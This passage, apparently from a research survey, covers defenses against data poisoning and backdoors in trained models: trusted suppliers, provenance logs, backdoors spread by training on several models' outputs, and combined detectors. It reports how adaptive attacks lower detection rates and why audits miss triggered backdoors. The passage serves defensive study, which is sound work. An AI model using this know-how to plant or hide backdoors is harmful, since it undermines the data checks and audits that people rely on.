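A developer can also make it harder for an attacker to contribute data, for example by accepting records only from known suppliers and logging where each record came from. The gap between 7% and 40% in the experiments on digits shows how valuable even a trusted summary of clean data can be. But relying on trusted data means giving up much of the open web or paying people to check it.

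Accepting data only from trusted sites does not keep out poisoned data if outsiders can post on those sites, as Graf and colleagues' simulated attacker did by commenting on other people's web pages. A trusted supplier may also pass on a fault unknowingly. Clarke and colleagues warn that this could happen when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs would serve as the clean data that strengthens the backdoor.

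They suggest removing or standardizing features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but have not tested this. The log of sources should therefore stay out of the training text so that a model can't learn to associate a behavior with a supplier's name.

### Several detectors together

Combining detectors forces an attacker to evade all of them. If three detectors each miss 30% of poisoned records independently, all three miss only 2.7%. But an attacker who knows the detectors can choose records that get past all three, so the misses are no longer independent. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If each detector independently flags 5% of clean records, together they flag about 14%.

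Detectors that examine different things are harder to evade at once. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combined a filter for training records with a test of the finished model, and tried them on text summarizers with 10% of the training data poisoned. Under an attack designed to weaken it, the filter found 73.8% of the poisoned records, down from 90.4%. The model test still flagged every poisoned model, but their average score was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold of 7.5, so an attack on both defenses at once might succeed.

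*Phantom Transfer* recommends combining records of the data's origin with checks of the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. In its audits, asking the model directly about its preferences raised an alarm in every test of models with a simple bias, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This worked much less well on backdoored models, probably because few of the questions contained the trigger.
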